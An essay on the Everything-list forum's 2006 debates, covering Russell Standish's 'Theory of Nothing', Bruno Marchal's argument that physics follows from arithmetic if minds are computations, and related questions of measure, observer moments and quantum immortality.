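# The Everything-list in 2006: Russell Standish's "Theory of Nothing" and the debates over computationalism

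## The Everything-list and the ideas its members shared by 2006

The Everything-list is a public email forum about the idea that all possible universes exist. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, founded it in January 1998. In 2006 one of its members, the physicist and mathematician Russell Standish, published *Theory of Nothing*, a book that starts from the premise that everything exists. Another member, the Brussels logician Bruno Marchal, spent much of that year defending his argument that if minds are computations, physics follows from arithmetic. Newcomers found the list hard to follow because its discussions were technical and kept referring back to older ones, as Standish remarks on his page about the book. Nobody had time to write the summary the list needed, and he wrote the book partly to supply one.

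### How the list began

The list grew out of a discussion on the Extropians list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai started a thread there on 11 January 1998 with the subject "algorithmic complexity of God". Another member pointed to a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In his reply of 15 January, Dai (1998) noted that the paper closely resembled one by the physicist Max Tegmark, although neither author had cited the other. Dai thought the idea that all possible universes exist was probably old, but that people had only recently realised it had "non-trivial implications". He doubted that the Extropians list was the place to pursue them.

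Less than four hours later, Dai (1998) announced the new list in *ANNOUNCE* and proposed some opening questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What probabilities should I give to being in one of them rather than another? Why do we take both past and future to be non-random, but the future to be more random than the past? He also offered three papers as a basis for discussion. Tegmark's and Schmidhuber's concerned what exists. The third, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined the doomsday argument, an attempt to estimate how long humanity will last from the position of one's own birth among all human births. It was relevant because a theory on which everything exists predicts nothing without an account of how observers should reason about their own place in it.

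Discussion opened on 19 January with Dai's thread "basic questions". Anyone could subscribe by email, and newcomers introduced themselves in what members called joining posts. In 2002 the list still had its home page on Dai's site, as the header of Dai (2002), *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, shows. By March 2006 it ran through Google Groups, which sent every message to all subscribers and kept a public copy. The Mail Archive keeps a second copy, and Issa Rice hosts a third, which preserves the dates in the message headers. The list was still active in November 2020, when Mindey I. (2020), *A universe where everything exists?*, drew replies there.

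### From many worlds to all worlds

The most familiar collection of worlds on the list came from quantum mechanics. Before anyone measures it, an electron's spin can be in a superposition, a state that combines "up" and "down". If the ordinary quantum equation applies to the physicist as well as to the electron, a measurement goes like this:

(a·up + b·down) × physicist ready → a·(up, physicist sees up) + b·(down, physicist sees down)

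Textbooks add a rule that one half of the right-hand side vanishes at random. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed leaving that rule out. Both halves then remain, and each contains a physicist who has seen one definite result. This is the many-worlds interpretation. Dai's thread on it, "lost in the many worlds", appeared within two weeks of the list's founding.

Everett's worlds differ in their histories, but they all obey the same laws. Tegmark dropped that restriction. He proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. A mathematical structure is a set of abstract elements with relations between them, such as the whole numbers with addition, or a curved four-dimensional space with fields in it. Our universe is special, on his view, only in containing parts complex enough to be aware of themselves. A universe like ours but with four dimensions of space would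 also exist. Gravity there would weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square, so planets would have no stable orbits. On Tegmark's view, we find ourselves in three dimensions because nobody like us lives in a universe with four.

Schmidhuber's collection consists of computable universes, so it requires an exact definition of computation. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. To add one to a binary number, the head starts at the right-hand end. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes two 1s to 0s and then a 0 to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). Turing also showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape.

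When we speak of "all programs", the choice of computer is usually thought not to matter. Marchal (2006), in *ROADMAP 1 (main acronyms)*, states this as Church's thesis: given unlimited memory, all computers can compute the same functions on the whole numbers. Schmidhuber could therefore treat a universe as whatever some program generates. For example, a few lines of code produce an unending history in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.

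One short program can generate every such universe. It alternates between the other programs, because some never stop and would keep later ones from starting. It runs the first program for one step, then the first and second for one step each, then the first three, and so on, so every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Marchal calls this kind of program the universal dovetailer.

Tegmark's collection of universes is wider than Schmidhuber's, which contains only those a program can generate. Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A universe containing a device that always answered this question correctly would be a mathematical structure, but no program could generate it. Dai attributed the difference between the two papers to the emphases of a physicist and a computer scientist. That understates the difference, because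 the papers disagree about which universes exist.

### Measure, observers and minds

Both proposals face an objection. In a message that John M (2006) quotes in full in his reply of 21 July, Marchal mentions that the physicist David Deutsch had criticised Schmidhuber's view. Marchal thought that his own theory would meet the same criticism, and be "quasi trivial", if it stopped at generating all computations. The statement that everything happens somewhere by itself gives no reason to expect one thing rather than another.

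Members looked for the missing content in a measure, a rule that gives weights to sets of worlds. They could not simply count worlds, because fractions of an infinite collection can depend on the order of counting. Half of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on seem to be even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number still appears once, but only every third one is even. Nothing about a collection of universes fixes the order in which to count them.

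Quantum mechanics has its own measure. In the electron example, the weights are the squared sizes of a and b, so if the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the physicist should expect "up" two times in three, although there are only two branches. For programs, members commonly proposed a weight of 1/2ⁿ for one of n binary digits, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin n times. A 10-digit program then has about a million times the weight of a 30-digit one. Universes with short descriptions therefore dominate, which gave members some hope of explaining why the world is orderly. The choice of computer does matter here, because it changes the lengths of programs. For any two computers, the difference is never more than a fixed amount, though that amount can be large.

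Weights on universes do not determine what an observer should expect to see, because a universe may contain many observers or none. Members therefore often gave weights to observer moments instead. An observer moment is one momentary state of an observer, including everything the observer knows at that moment, such as you reading this word and remembering the start of the sentence. Hal Finney, a programmer who had also been on the Extropians list, raised a problem for this idea in June 2002. Suppose you can run a very pleasant experience twice, identically, or run it once along with a slightly less pleasant one. The average pleasantness is higher in the first case, but the second contains two different experiences. Whether the repeat adds anything depends on whether running a moment again increases its weight. In the subject line of a reply, Dai rejected the assumption that an observer should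 reason as if drawn at random from all observers. Members used the same terms to discuss these questions but did not agree on the answers.

They also separated the first person, what a subject experiences, from the third person, what an outside observer would record. A patient under general anaesthetic may experience going straight from counting backwards to waking up, while the surgeon's notes cover three hours. List members relied on this distinction often. Everett's measurement involves no randomness when described in the third person, because both results occur, but in the first person each physicist sees one result and could not have predicted which.

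Papaioannou (2006), answering a message of 5 September, defended a strong version of the first-person view. If one program has the experience of the first second of a life, and another program, in a different place and at a different time, has the experience of the next second, Papaioannou held that together they make two seconds of continuous experience, because nothing in either would reveal a gap.

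That claim presupposes that a program can have experiences. For this, the list relied on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. If a surgeon replaced one of your brain cells with an electronic part that responded to every signal in the same way, a functionalist would expect you to notice nothing, even as the surgeon went on to replace the rest. Computationalism adds that a digital computer could do the work of the whole brain. Marchal made this personal by asking whether you would say yes to a doctor who offered you a digital brain.

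Members of the list treated computationalism more as a working assumption than as a shared belief. In August 2006 Stathis Papaioannou named its truth as one of two sticking points in recent threads, and thought the question came down to faith. Peter Jones (2006), posting as 1Z, called the summary fair but replied that the word "computationalism" could mean four different things.

### The participants in 2006

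Standish had the broadest aim of the group. He wanted to summarise the list and also place its subject within the wider philosophical literature. Marchal wrote long, apologetic messages full of logic, in a second language, and worried about losing people. In "ROADMAP 1" he joked that another member, Norman Samish, would accuse him of driving readers away if he got too technical.

Papaioannou often set out the possible positions before choosing among them. He wrote that he would bet on computationalism but could not say that he was sure. Jones persistently criticized Marchal. When Marchal objected that Jones had portrayed him as treating numbers as real things, Jones answered that anyone who believes in the universal dovetailer and not in matter believes in immaterial entities, and is therefore a Platonist. Brent Meeker liked to bring in physics, and agreed with Jones about mathematics. In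 the thread on numbers, Meeker (2006) praised Jones's essay comparing six philosophies of mathematics and asked whether he could forward it to the mailing list of Victor Stenger, an American physicist.

John Mikes, who signed as John M, had no patience with number theory and cheerfully admitted to knowing none. He challenged Marchal to describe the taste of vanilla "by manipulating ordinary numbers". David Nyman is probably the "David" for whom Marchal wrote "ROADMAP 1". Nyman (2017) was still discussing these questions with Marchal on the list in *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*.

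### The year in outline

- **March and April.** A thread called "Why is there something rather than nothing?" was running by 6 March, when Ben Udell (2006) wrote in it. Dai, by now an occasional presence, started two threads: "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure" on 29 March and "why can't we erase information?" on 9 April.
- **May.** Standish's book came out from Booksurge Australia. The British bookseller Eden lists it under May 2006; Standish himself gives only the year.
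- **21 July.** Marchal posted "This is not the roadmap". A member named George had suggested that he write a roadmap to his work, and Marchal was thinking aloud about how to do it. Mikes replied the same day.
- **August and September.** "Computationalism and supervenience", a thread on how minds depend on physical activity, was under way by 21 August. Meeker was still posting in it on 14 September.
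- **October.** George Levy wrote under the subject "Maudlin's argument" on 2 October, in a message that Papaioannou quotes. The subject was a paper by the philosopher Tim Maudlin on computation and consciousness. Marchal wrote in the thread on 3 October, Meeker on 6 October and Jones on 7 October.
- **1 November.** Marchal posted "ROADMAP 1 (main acronyms)", the first instalment of the guide he had put off in July.
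- **7 November.** Meeker sent his praise of Jones's essay to "Numbers, Machine and Father Ted", a thread on the nature of mathematics that took part of its name from an Irish television comedy.

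## Standish's position: everything that can be described exists, and adds up to nothing

Standish's book combines the premise that everything exists with a version of the anthropic principle, which holds that whatever we observe must be compatible with our existence within it. On his website, HPCoders, Standish explains that the more a theory includes, the less it predicts, so the ultimate theory of everything is "just a theory of nothing". He attributes whatever his theory does predict to the anthropic premise, because that premise links the laws of physics to the laws of psychology.

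### Why everything contains no information

Standish defines "everything" as all infinite strings of 0s and 1s. He calls each string a description and the whole collection the Plenitude. *Why Occam's Razor* (Standish, 2018), which he first posted online in January 2000, contains much of the book's mathematics and gives every string the same weight. The Plenitude also includes any of Tegmark's mathematical structures whose theorems a program can list, since their axioms can be written in binary.

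There are as many infinite strings as there are real numbers, so no program can list them all. The universal dovetailer can only produce all their finite beginnings. Schmidhuber had emphasized how easily one short program generates every universe. Standish has no such program and simply assumes that the strings exist.

He then argues that this enormous assumption is no assumption at all. Information measures how much a message rules out. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. A message that the first digit is 1 rules out half of them and carries one bit of information. Singling out one string takes ten bits. A message that includes every string rules out nothing, so it carries no information. The publisher's description of *Theory of Nothing* refers to a library of realities whose sum contains no information, an image taken from Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library that holds every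 possible book. One reader, Austin Torney, wrote a poem in which a little hut next door to the library is said to hold the same information.

The book gives a formula for the complexity of what an observer sees:

C = L − log₂ ω

Here L is the length of the strings, and ω is the number of strings of that length that the observer treats as the same. If an observer reads the first two digits of a ten-digit string and ignores the other eight, there are 2⁸ = 256 strings with any given first two digits. The complexity C is therefore 10 − 8 = 2 bits, and a string picked at random has that meaning with probability 256/1,024, or 1/4. An observer who ignores all ten digits treats all 1,024 strings as the same, so the complexity is 0 bits and the probability is 1.

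The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't follow that the Plenitude is the same as nothing. "All of them" carries no information only for someone who already knows what the 1,024 strings are. A library with every book and a library with no books are equally useless to a reader looking for an answer, but they are still different libraries. The argument does remove one kind of arbitrariness, because if everything exists, nobody has to explain why these laws exist and others don't. It doesn't explain why there should be strings at all, or why they should have equal weights.

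### Where simplicity comes from

If all strings count equally, a preference for simple worlds has to come from somewhere else. Standish finds it in the observer. He models an observer as a rule that reads some finite number of digits and then assigns a meaning. The rule must reach its answer in a finite time, or the observer "simply ceases to be". The probability of a meaning s is

P(s) = sum of 2^(−|p|) over every beginning p that the observer reads as s,

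where |p| is the number of digits in p. If an observer sees a cat whenever a string begins with 0 or with 110, the probability of a cat is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The complexity is −log₂ P, here about 0.68 bits. With strings of one fixed length this becomes the book's formula.

When the observer's rule is that of a suitable universal computer, P is the Solomonoff–Levin distribution, which the mathematicians Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed as a general theory of prediction. Complexity then equals, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing described. Simple descriptions fix fewer digits, so more strings share them. Standish calls this result the Occam's razor theorem, after the maxim that one should not multiply entities without need. He intends it to explain why scientists who choose the simpler theory so often turn out to be right. In Schmidhuber's version,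 the preference for simplicity comes from the computer that generates all the universes, the "Great Programmer". Standish needs no such computer because the observers' own rules produce the preference.

The theorem does not by itself establish Standish's conclusion that we should find ourselves in one of the simplest worlds that can support observers. The conclusion also requires the complicated worlds to have little weight in total, not just individually, and their weights depend on the observer's rule. Suppose 0 stands for one simple world, and 1 followed by any three binary digits stands for one of eight complicated worlds. The simple world has weight 1/2 and each complicated one has 1/16. The simple world is eight times as likely as any one of the others, but an observer is as likely to be in some complicated world as in the simple one.

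Taken alone, the theorem would also predict that we observe a blank, since that is the simplest thing to observe. Standish calls this the Occam catastrophe. His second premise is meant to prevent it, because a blank world contains no observers. He admits that the premise is a substantial assumption, writing that we might be living in a virtual reality whose visible laws could not have produced us.

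### The White Rabbit problem

The philosopher John Leslie had raised a serious objection to theories of this kind. If all possible universes exist, some match ours exactly up to this moment and then become chaotic. Why should we expect ours to stay orderly? Leslie called this the failure of induction. Members of the list called it the White Rabbit problem, a name Standish traces to a report Marchal wrote in 1995.

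Schmidhuber's answer was the speed prior, which gives less weight to worlds that take longer to compute, as well as to those that need longer descriptions. The Great Programmer works in rounds. In round ten, a three-digit program gets 2⁷ = 128 steps, while a nine-digit program gets only two. A history full of lawless events has no short program, so its computation makes almost no progress. Schmidhuber accepted that quantum events, which look random, must therefore follow some short, fast program that nobody has yet found. Standish could not use this answer, because it requires a machine with limited resources and his strings simply exist.

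He worked out a different one with Alastair Malcolm, another member, in emails to the list in July 1999. Evolution has made us good at classifying patterns despite errors. An animal has to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly and in bad light, so it uses a limited number of digits and treats the rest as noise. Each compact description therefore has a set of random variants that look the same to the observer, and this set shrinks exponentially as the description grows. For air to condense into a fire-breathing dragon, Standish says, a description would have to specify the states of some 10³⁰ molecules. Even at one bit per molecule, the probability is 1 in 2 to the power 10³⁰.

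This may not work if all continuations are equally likely, as Standish's equal weights imply. Imagine an observer who has read a thousand digits in which 0 and 1 alternate. Of the 1,024 ways to fill the next ten places, exactly one continues the pattern, and the previous thousand digits don't make it any more likely. The filter helps with most of the others, because they look like static, which a good classifier ignores. But the observer also has to go on seeing the room. If that depends on later digits, a run describing a room is exactly as improbable as an equally long run describing a dragon. If the observer ignores the later digits, something else has to explain why the room is still visible.

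Treating the first digits as a program, from which the observer's rule computes all that follows, solves the problem. An orderly future then needs no further digits, while a dragon needs 10³⁰ of them. Standish seems to have this in mind when he compares the dragon with a short specification of the big bang and the laws of physics. But the observer now computes a whole universe from a program, which was the Great Programmer's job. This solution also fits badly with the lion example, because the theorem about short programs requires a universal computer, while the filter requires something much more tolerant of error. Standish himself points out that one wrong digit usually changes a Turing machine's output completely, and he looks to artificial neural networks for the tolerance his observers need. Noise-filtering explains why randomness would not look like magic, but not why there is a lawful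 world behind the noise.

Members still disagreed about this a year after the book came out. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, described three groups of people with identical evidence. The first group live under our laws of physics until 1 November 2007 and then under new ones. The second keep the same laws through the year. The third live in what looks like our universe but is only a chance fluctuation in a uniform gas. Nelson wrote that the odds that we belong to the second group are surely very high, but asked how we can justify that mathematically.

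### Two postulates and a derivation of quantum mechanics

Standish's most ambitious argument starts from two assumptions about conscious observers, TIME and PROJECTION. TIME is the assumption that observers find themselves in time, since even a Turing machine needs time to separate one state from the next. PROJECTION is the assumption that a simple description gives a collection of possible experiences, each of which some observer has. Nobody can tell in advance which of these observers they will be, so the result seems random to each one. Standish defends PROJECTION by comparing it to Darwinian evolution, in which a simple process of variation and selection produces very complex results.

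Write ψ for the collection of possibilities at one time. An observation divides it into parts ψₐ, one for each outcome a, with probabilities μₐ that add up to 1. So far this describes a coin toss as well as an electron. The derivation then goes on as follows:

1. Standish defines the sum of two outcomes as "either one or the other", so that the probabilities of separate outcomes add.
2. He extends this rule to outcomes that overlap. Some sums now have "probabilities" above 1, so they cannot stand for possible results.
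3. He interprets the multipliers in these sums as weights on observers who choose to measure different things. The most general weights, he says, are complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1.
4. He uses the probabilities to define an inner product, which gives lengths and angles to states. A standard axiom about the limits of probabilities makes the resulting space complete, and a complete space of this kind is a Hilbert space, the setting of quantum theory.
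5. He assumes that each part ψₐ evolves by the same law as the whole, so the law must be linear. Since the total probability must always be 1, the law has the form of Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of change in quantum mechanics.

Everett's many worlds began as an interpretation of quantum mechanics, whereas Standish derives quantum mechanics from many worlds. By his own account, the derivation lacks one postulate, the rule that connects position and momentum with particular mathematical operations, and he refers readers to Victor Stenger for it. Without that rule, the derivation gives the general form of quantum theory but no particles, forces or Planck's constant.

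The derivation depends most on its third step. To explain what a negative number of observers could mean, Standish uses the spin of an electron. The states "up plus down" and "up minus down" give the same results when one measures spin vertically, and opposite results when one measures it horizontally. But this is a fact of quantum mechanics, the theory he is trying to derive, and TIME and PROJECTION don't imply that any two measurements are related in this way. Standish's reason for choosing complex numbers, that they are "the most general", is also weak, because mathematicians have worked out versions of quantum theory with real numbers and with quaternions, which have three independent square roots of −1 instead of one.

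The fourth step needs little further argument to reach the familiar rule that probability is the square of an amplitude, because Standish builds the probabilities into the definition of length. The same can be done for a fair coin, which isn't quantum at all. If heads and tails each have amplitude √½, squaring gives each a probability of 1/2. The quantum case differs from the coin only when there is a second kind of measurement that is incompatible with the first, as in the earlier spin example.

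The fifth step assumes that the branches do not affect one another. Standish notes that the physicist Steven Weinberg tried to construct a nonlinear quantum theory and had great difficulty keeping causes before effects. He suggests that nonlinear terms would mix the branches over time. This is a reason to want linearity, but it doesn't show that any observer must have it.

In 2001 the physicist Lucien Hardy derived quantum theory more carefully, from five axioms, which makes clear where the derivation excludes classical physics. Classical probability satisfies four of the axioms but violates the fifth, which requires a continuous path between any two pure states. Standish's derivation excludes classical physics in a sentence about which weights are the most general.

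### Quantum immortality and the two sampling assumptions

PROJECTION has an odd consequence for death. If a quantum device either kills a sleeper instantly or does nothing each morning, with equal weight, then after ten mornings the sleeper survives in branches with a total weight of 1/1,024. A friend watching should expect the sleeper to die, but the sleeper experiences only the branches in which they wake up. If there is always some branch in which a person lives on, then nobody ever dies from their own point of view, an idea known as quantum immortality. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Marchal both published versions of it in 1988, and Standish devotes much of his eighth chapter to it.

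Tegmark, who had discussed the experiment in 1998, objected that most people lose consciousness gradually as they die, so there is no sharp line between branches with experience and branches without it. Survival can also be dreadful, because most of the branches in which someone survives a normally fatal bullet may contain a badly injured person. Finally, the argument assumes that a continuation always exists, which members called the "no cul-de-sac" conjecture.

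Jacques Mallah, a list member whom Standish thanks in his paper, pressed a statistical objection. If people live for ever from their own point of view, nearly all of their observer moments come at enormous ages. A typical moment should then belong to someone thousands of years old, but you find yourself at an ordinary human age.

Whether this refutes quantum immortality depends on which moments you may regard yourself as drawn from. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present moment were drawn from all observer moments, in proportion to their weights. Under the relative assumption (RSSA), you start from your present moment and consider only what could follow it. For the sleeper, counting one moment a day, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and add up to 2. Under ASSA, the chance that a moment falls on the tenth morning or later is 1/1,024, so very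 old sleepers are rare and you have little reason to expect to find yourself one. Under RSSA, you divide by the weight of the surviving branches each morning, so the chance of waking is always 1.

Standish sides with the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA). On that view Mallah's objection fails, because you don't land on a random age but pass through thirty on the way to a thousand. But dividing by the surviving weight assumes that death is not a possible next outcome, which the critics dispute. Moreover, Standish's argument for simplicity does sample across all universes, so he needs something like the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA) to predict which laws we should find, and RSSA to predict what we should see tomorrow.

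In the thread that Nelson started, Marchal objected that nobody had defined the class from which ASSA supposes we are drawn, a problem that comes before any question of weights. On some definitions, one should expect to be a bacterium. He thought that RSSA combined with computationalism defined the class exactly, as every computation that passes through your current state. But some of those computations continue in aberrant ways, so the White Rabbit problem returns.

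Nelson considered ASSA together with the Solomonoff–Levin distribution. If you have more weight when a shorter program can locate you, you might have reason to build a giant arrow pointing at yourself. Nelson also saw a possible test in astronomy. A Turing machine computes events one after another, so one might expect some trace of that order in the sky, but astronomers see a universe that looks much the same everywhere and in every direction.

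Dai, who by then had given up the combination, proposed dropping the odds. He regarded himself as living in all the universes that fit his evidence, and cared very little about the complicated ones. In practice this is nearly, but not quite, the same as thinking them improbable. For example, someone might prefer an apple in universe A and an orange in universe B to apples in both, and prefer apples in both to oranges in both. No odds can produce that ranking, because a gamble between two fruits is never worth more than the better fruit.

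### Müller's later theory

In 2020 Müller, a physicist in Vienna, published a theory that has much in common with Standish's. *Law without law* starts from the state of an observer and assumes no external world. Its one postulate is that universal induction, Solomonoff's method of prediction, determines the probabilities of what the observer sees next. From this Müller proves that, in the long run, observers will find things behaving as if there were an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws.

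The postulate applies to what comes next, so it is closer to RSSA than to ASSA. Unlike Standish's equal weights, it makes future regularity more likely when the past has been regular. Müller uses this against Boltzmann brains, observers who form by chance out of disorder with a full set of false memories, much like Nelson's third group. But the postulate assumes that induction works, so it cannot explain why it does. Standish at least tried to derive the bias towards simplicity from an unbiased starting point.

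Müller is more cautious than Standish about physics. He suggests that his framework might explain some basic quantum phenomena, such as correlations between distant particles that cannot be used to send a signal. Standish had derived nearly the whole quantum formalism from his two postulates, but his steps are much easier to doubt.

They also differ over what exists. In his 2026 slides *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller sets aside questions such as whether there is one world or a multiverse. He asks only "What should I expect to observe / experience?", including in experiments whose results only one person can observe, such as duplication and death. The usual way to answer is to locate yourself in the world, predict how the world will change, and infer from that what you will observe. This method fails for Freya. A machine in a closed laboratory copies her, then destroys whichever copy is slower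 to say where in the room she is. A physicist outside who doesn't know about the copying would assume that there was a single fact about what Freya saw.

The 132 references in *Law without law* include two early papers by Marchal, from 1988 and 1991, and Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, but nothing by Standish.

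## Marchal's position: if minds are computations, physics follows from arithmetic

Standish assumes that every string exists and asks what observers would make of them, whereas Marchal starts from the claim that you could survive with a digital computer in place of your brain. He argues that anyone who accepts this must stop treating physics as fundamental, because the laws of physics would have to follow from facts about whole numbers. He developed the argument in two French theses, at Brussels in 1994 and at Lille in 1998. *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal 2004) gives an English version in eight steps, and Marchal was still sending list members to it in 2006. In January of that year he also recommended his June 2001 conversation on the list with Joel Dobrzelewski as the simplest version (Marchal 2006).

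### The three premises

On 1 November 2006 Marchal defined COMP as YD + CT + AR: "yes doctor", the Church thesis and arithmetical realism.

Saying yes to the doctor means accepting that at some level of detail, a digital copy of your parts would leave your experience unchanged. Marchal calls this the substitution level. It might be the level of brain cells, molecules, or something finer still, and the doctor can only bet on which. If your mind depended on more than your brain, even on the whole Milky Way, the doctor would have to copy all of it, and Marchal thinks the argument would still go through. The premise therefore fails only if no digital copy, however detailed, would preserve your experience.

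Papaioannou had asked why one should start from computationalism at all. On 3 November Marchal suggested that one reason might be that it gives a definite notion of "everything", whereas Tegmark's collection of all mathematics is "highly ambiguous". For example, a collection can be too large to count from inside one mathematical structure and countable from outside it, but what a machine can compute doesn't vary in this way. And under the Church thesis, all computers with unlimited memory can compute the same functions, so "all programs" means the same thing whichever programming language you start from.

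Arithmetical realism is the premise that statements of elementary arithmetic are true or false whatever anyone thinks. This includes statements about whether a given program will ever stop. Marchal distinguishes it from the stronger view that only numbers exist. Jones had written the day before the roadmap that numbers "don't exist AT ALL", and he did not think the distinction was enough to defend Marchal's position.

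### Teleportation, delay and duplication

Step one is teleportation. A machine in Brussels records a traveller's state at the substitution level, destroys the body and sends the record to Helsinki, where another machine builds a new body from local material. Someone who said yes to the doctor should expect to arrive, because the new body, like the digital brain, is a replacement made from a description.

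In step two, the machine in Helsinki waits a year. Marchal imagines two diaries, one that the traveller carries and one that an outside observer keeps. Only the observer's diary records the delay, because the machines destroy and rebuild the traveller's diary along with its owner. Marchal uses these diaries to define the first-person and third-person points of view, so he needs no theory of consciousness to tell them apart.

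In step three, machines in Washington and Moscow both rebuild the traveller. Before leaving Brussels, the traveller tries to predict which city they will write in their diary. Naming either city will be wrong for one of the copies, and "both" will be wrong for each of them, because neither copy will feel that it is in two places. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy, and he gives each city a probability of 1/2 because the two play the same role.

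Now suppose the copies return to Brussels and go through the machines again, ten times in all. This produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 travellers, and every possible sequence of ten cities appears in exactly one diary. There are 210 ways to arrange four visits to Washington among the ten trips, 252 ways to arrange five and 210 ways to arrange six. So 672 of the 1,024 travellers have been to Washington four to six times, and only 2 have always gone to the same city.

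No rule for predicting the next city does better than tossing a coin. Suppose every copy predicts that it will arrive in the city it didn't see last time. In each round, every traveller splits into one copy for whom the rule was right and one for whom it was wrong. After ten rounds, one of the 1,024 copies has been right every time, and 672 have been right four to six times, as expected from coin tosses.

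Most diaries have no hidden pattern either. After a hundred rounds there are 2¹⁰⁰ diaries, but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs with under ninety binary digits. Fewer than one diary in a thousand can therefore come from a program more than ten digits shorter than the diary. But an outside observer can predict the whole result, since all the diaries will exist.

The traveller in Brussels may not be ignorant of anything, since he knows that there will be one copy in each city and what each will write. In July 2006 Papaioannou argued with another member, Lee Corbin, about a species whose members believe that they wake up as a different person every day. Papaioannou held that they could know everything about their biology and still not be wrong to believe this. Corbin thought they would be wrong in an important sense. If Papaioannou was right, there may be no further fact about which copy the traveller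 will be. The diaries show that no single city can be the right prediction for both copies. The rest of the argument depends on the further step of treating that as a probability.

Marchal's best support for this step is the case where the machines duplicate a roomful of people together. Those people can bet against each other on which city they will arrive in and settle the bets there. Everyone within each group sees the same result, so it looks like an objective random event. Marchal calls this the first-person plural. Everett's theory explains in the same way why physicists in the same laboratory agree about a measurement that in fact had both outcomes.

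### Originals and simulations

Step four delays the reconstruction in Moscow but not in Washington. The traveller can't notice the delay, so Marchal concludes that the odds stay the same. He has to assume that only differences the traveller could notice affect the odds, because a delay that nobody can notice might still change a copy's weight. In the earlier electron example, the two branches had weights of 2/3 and 1/3, but neither physicist could tell from the inside which weight their own branch had. Marchal later applies the same assumption to delays of any length.

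In step five, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without destroying the body, and a copy appears in Amsterdam. Marchal treats this as a duplication in which one copy arrives in Brussels with no delay. The probability of finding yourself in Amsterdam is therefore 1/2 again, even though the traveller in Brussels was only scanned. Marchal admits that this is counterintuitive. If the traveller was certain of staying in Brussels, the copy in Amsterdam knows that this was wrong but will never convince the person in Brussels.

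The philosopher Robert Nozick held that you are whichever later person continues you most closely. If closeness depends on place and bodily continuity, you are the person in Brussels, and your chance of finding yourself in Amsterdam is zero. Marchal replies that COMP is incompatible with closeness of this kind. This is a fair reply to anyone who has accepted the earlier steps of his argument, but a follower of Nozick could take the incompatibility as a reason not to accept them.

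Step six replaces the real cities with simulations. By the first premise, a computer can run the traveller, and it can also feed the traveller's senses a simulated Washington or Moscow. A rough simulation might be convincing for a minute, and a more detailed one for longer. During that time the traveller can't tell the simulation from the real city, so Marchal again leaves the odds unchanged.

### Running every program

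Step seven introduces the universal dovetailer, the program that generates every program and runs them all a little at a time. One might hope to simplify it by leaving out programs that never stop. Marchal shows why this is impossible. Suppose a list P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on contained exactly the programs that always finish. One could then write a program g that takes a number n, runs the nth program on n, and adds one. This program always finishes, so it must be somewhere on the list, say as Pₖ. But then

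Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1,

which is impossible. No method can sort out the programs that always finish, so the dovetailer has to take all of them and keep switching.

It also has to try every input. Each job is a triple of numbers giving the program, the input and the number of steps. One possible schedule takes the triples in order of their sum, with one round for each sum. The first round contains only program 1 on input 1 for one step. The second round has three jobs: program 1 on input 1 for two steps, program 1 on input 2 for one step, and program 2 on input 1 for one step. Program 5 on input 7 reaches its millionth step in round 1,000,010. Every round has a finite number of jobs, so every job eventually runs.

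If a physical computer runs this program forever, in a universe that lasts long enough, it will eventually produce your present state. It will do so infinitely often, because infinitely many programs compute that state in slightly different ways. Each occurrence is a virtual reconstruction like those in step six, with a delay like those in step four.

According to Marchal, if you let go of a pen, what you should expect to see depends on all the computations that pass through your present state and on the weight of each continuation. On his view, a physicist who predicts that the pen will fall is predicting, knowingly or not, that it falls in most of those continuations by weight. This holds even if your body is an ordinary physical one, because you can't tell from your experience which occurrence of that state you are.

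If Marchal's argument is right, it also undermines Schmidhuber's idea that our universe is the output of one particular program. Such a program would make us computable, and our experience would then depend on every computation that passes through our states, not only on that program. In the 2007 thread "measure problem", Marchal called the hypothesis of a computable physical universe "just untenable" and thought that most people on the list, apart from beginners, no longer had trouble with first-person indeterminacy.

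One can still avoid the conclusion by supposing that the universe is too small to run the dovetailer for long. Marchal thinks this is ad hoc, and the movie graph argument in step eight is meant to show that no physical computer is needed.

### The missing measure

Marchal had argued that if COMP is true, there must be a measure and physics must consist of it, but he had not derived that measure. In January 2001 he told Schmidhuber that he was "at a billion miles" from isolating the right measure, if it existed. The 2004 paper still leaves this as a problem.

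His message to Schmidhuber explains the difficulty. Let Sₙ be the set of all occurrences of your present state in the dovetailer's first n steps. Because you can't notice delays, you can't assume that you are in S₁₀₀ and not in the later part of S₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. You have to consider them all:

S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₃ ∪ …

Marchal wrote that giving each occurrence the same weight produces "white noise", so the weights have to apply to whole computational histories. There are uncountably many such histories, because the dovetailer also feeds its programs every possible stream of data.

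Schmidhuber called this nonsense, since anyone could count the dovetailer's steps and outputs. Marchal agreed that the dovetailer only ever produces the finite beginnings of infinite strings. But he argued that because the traveller can't tell how far the dovetailer has got, the traveller has to take every infinite string into account. Schmidhuber was right about the dovetailer's output, but his objection doesn't settle what the traveller should expect.

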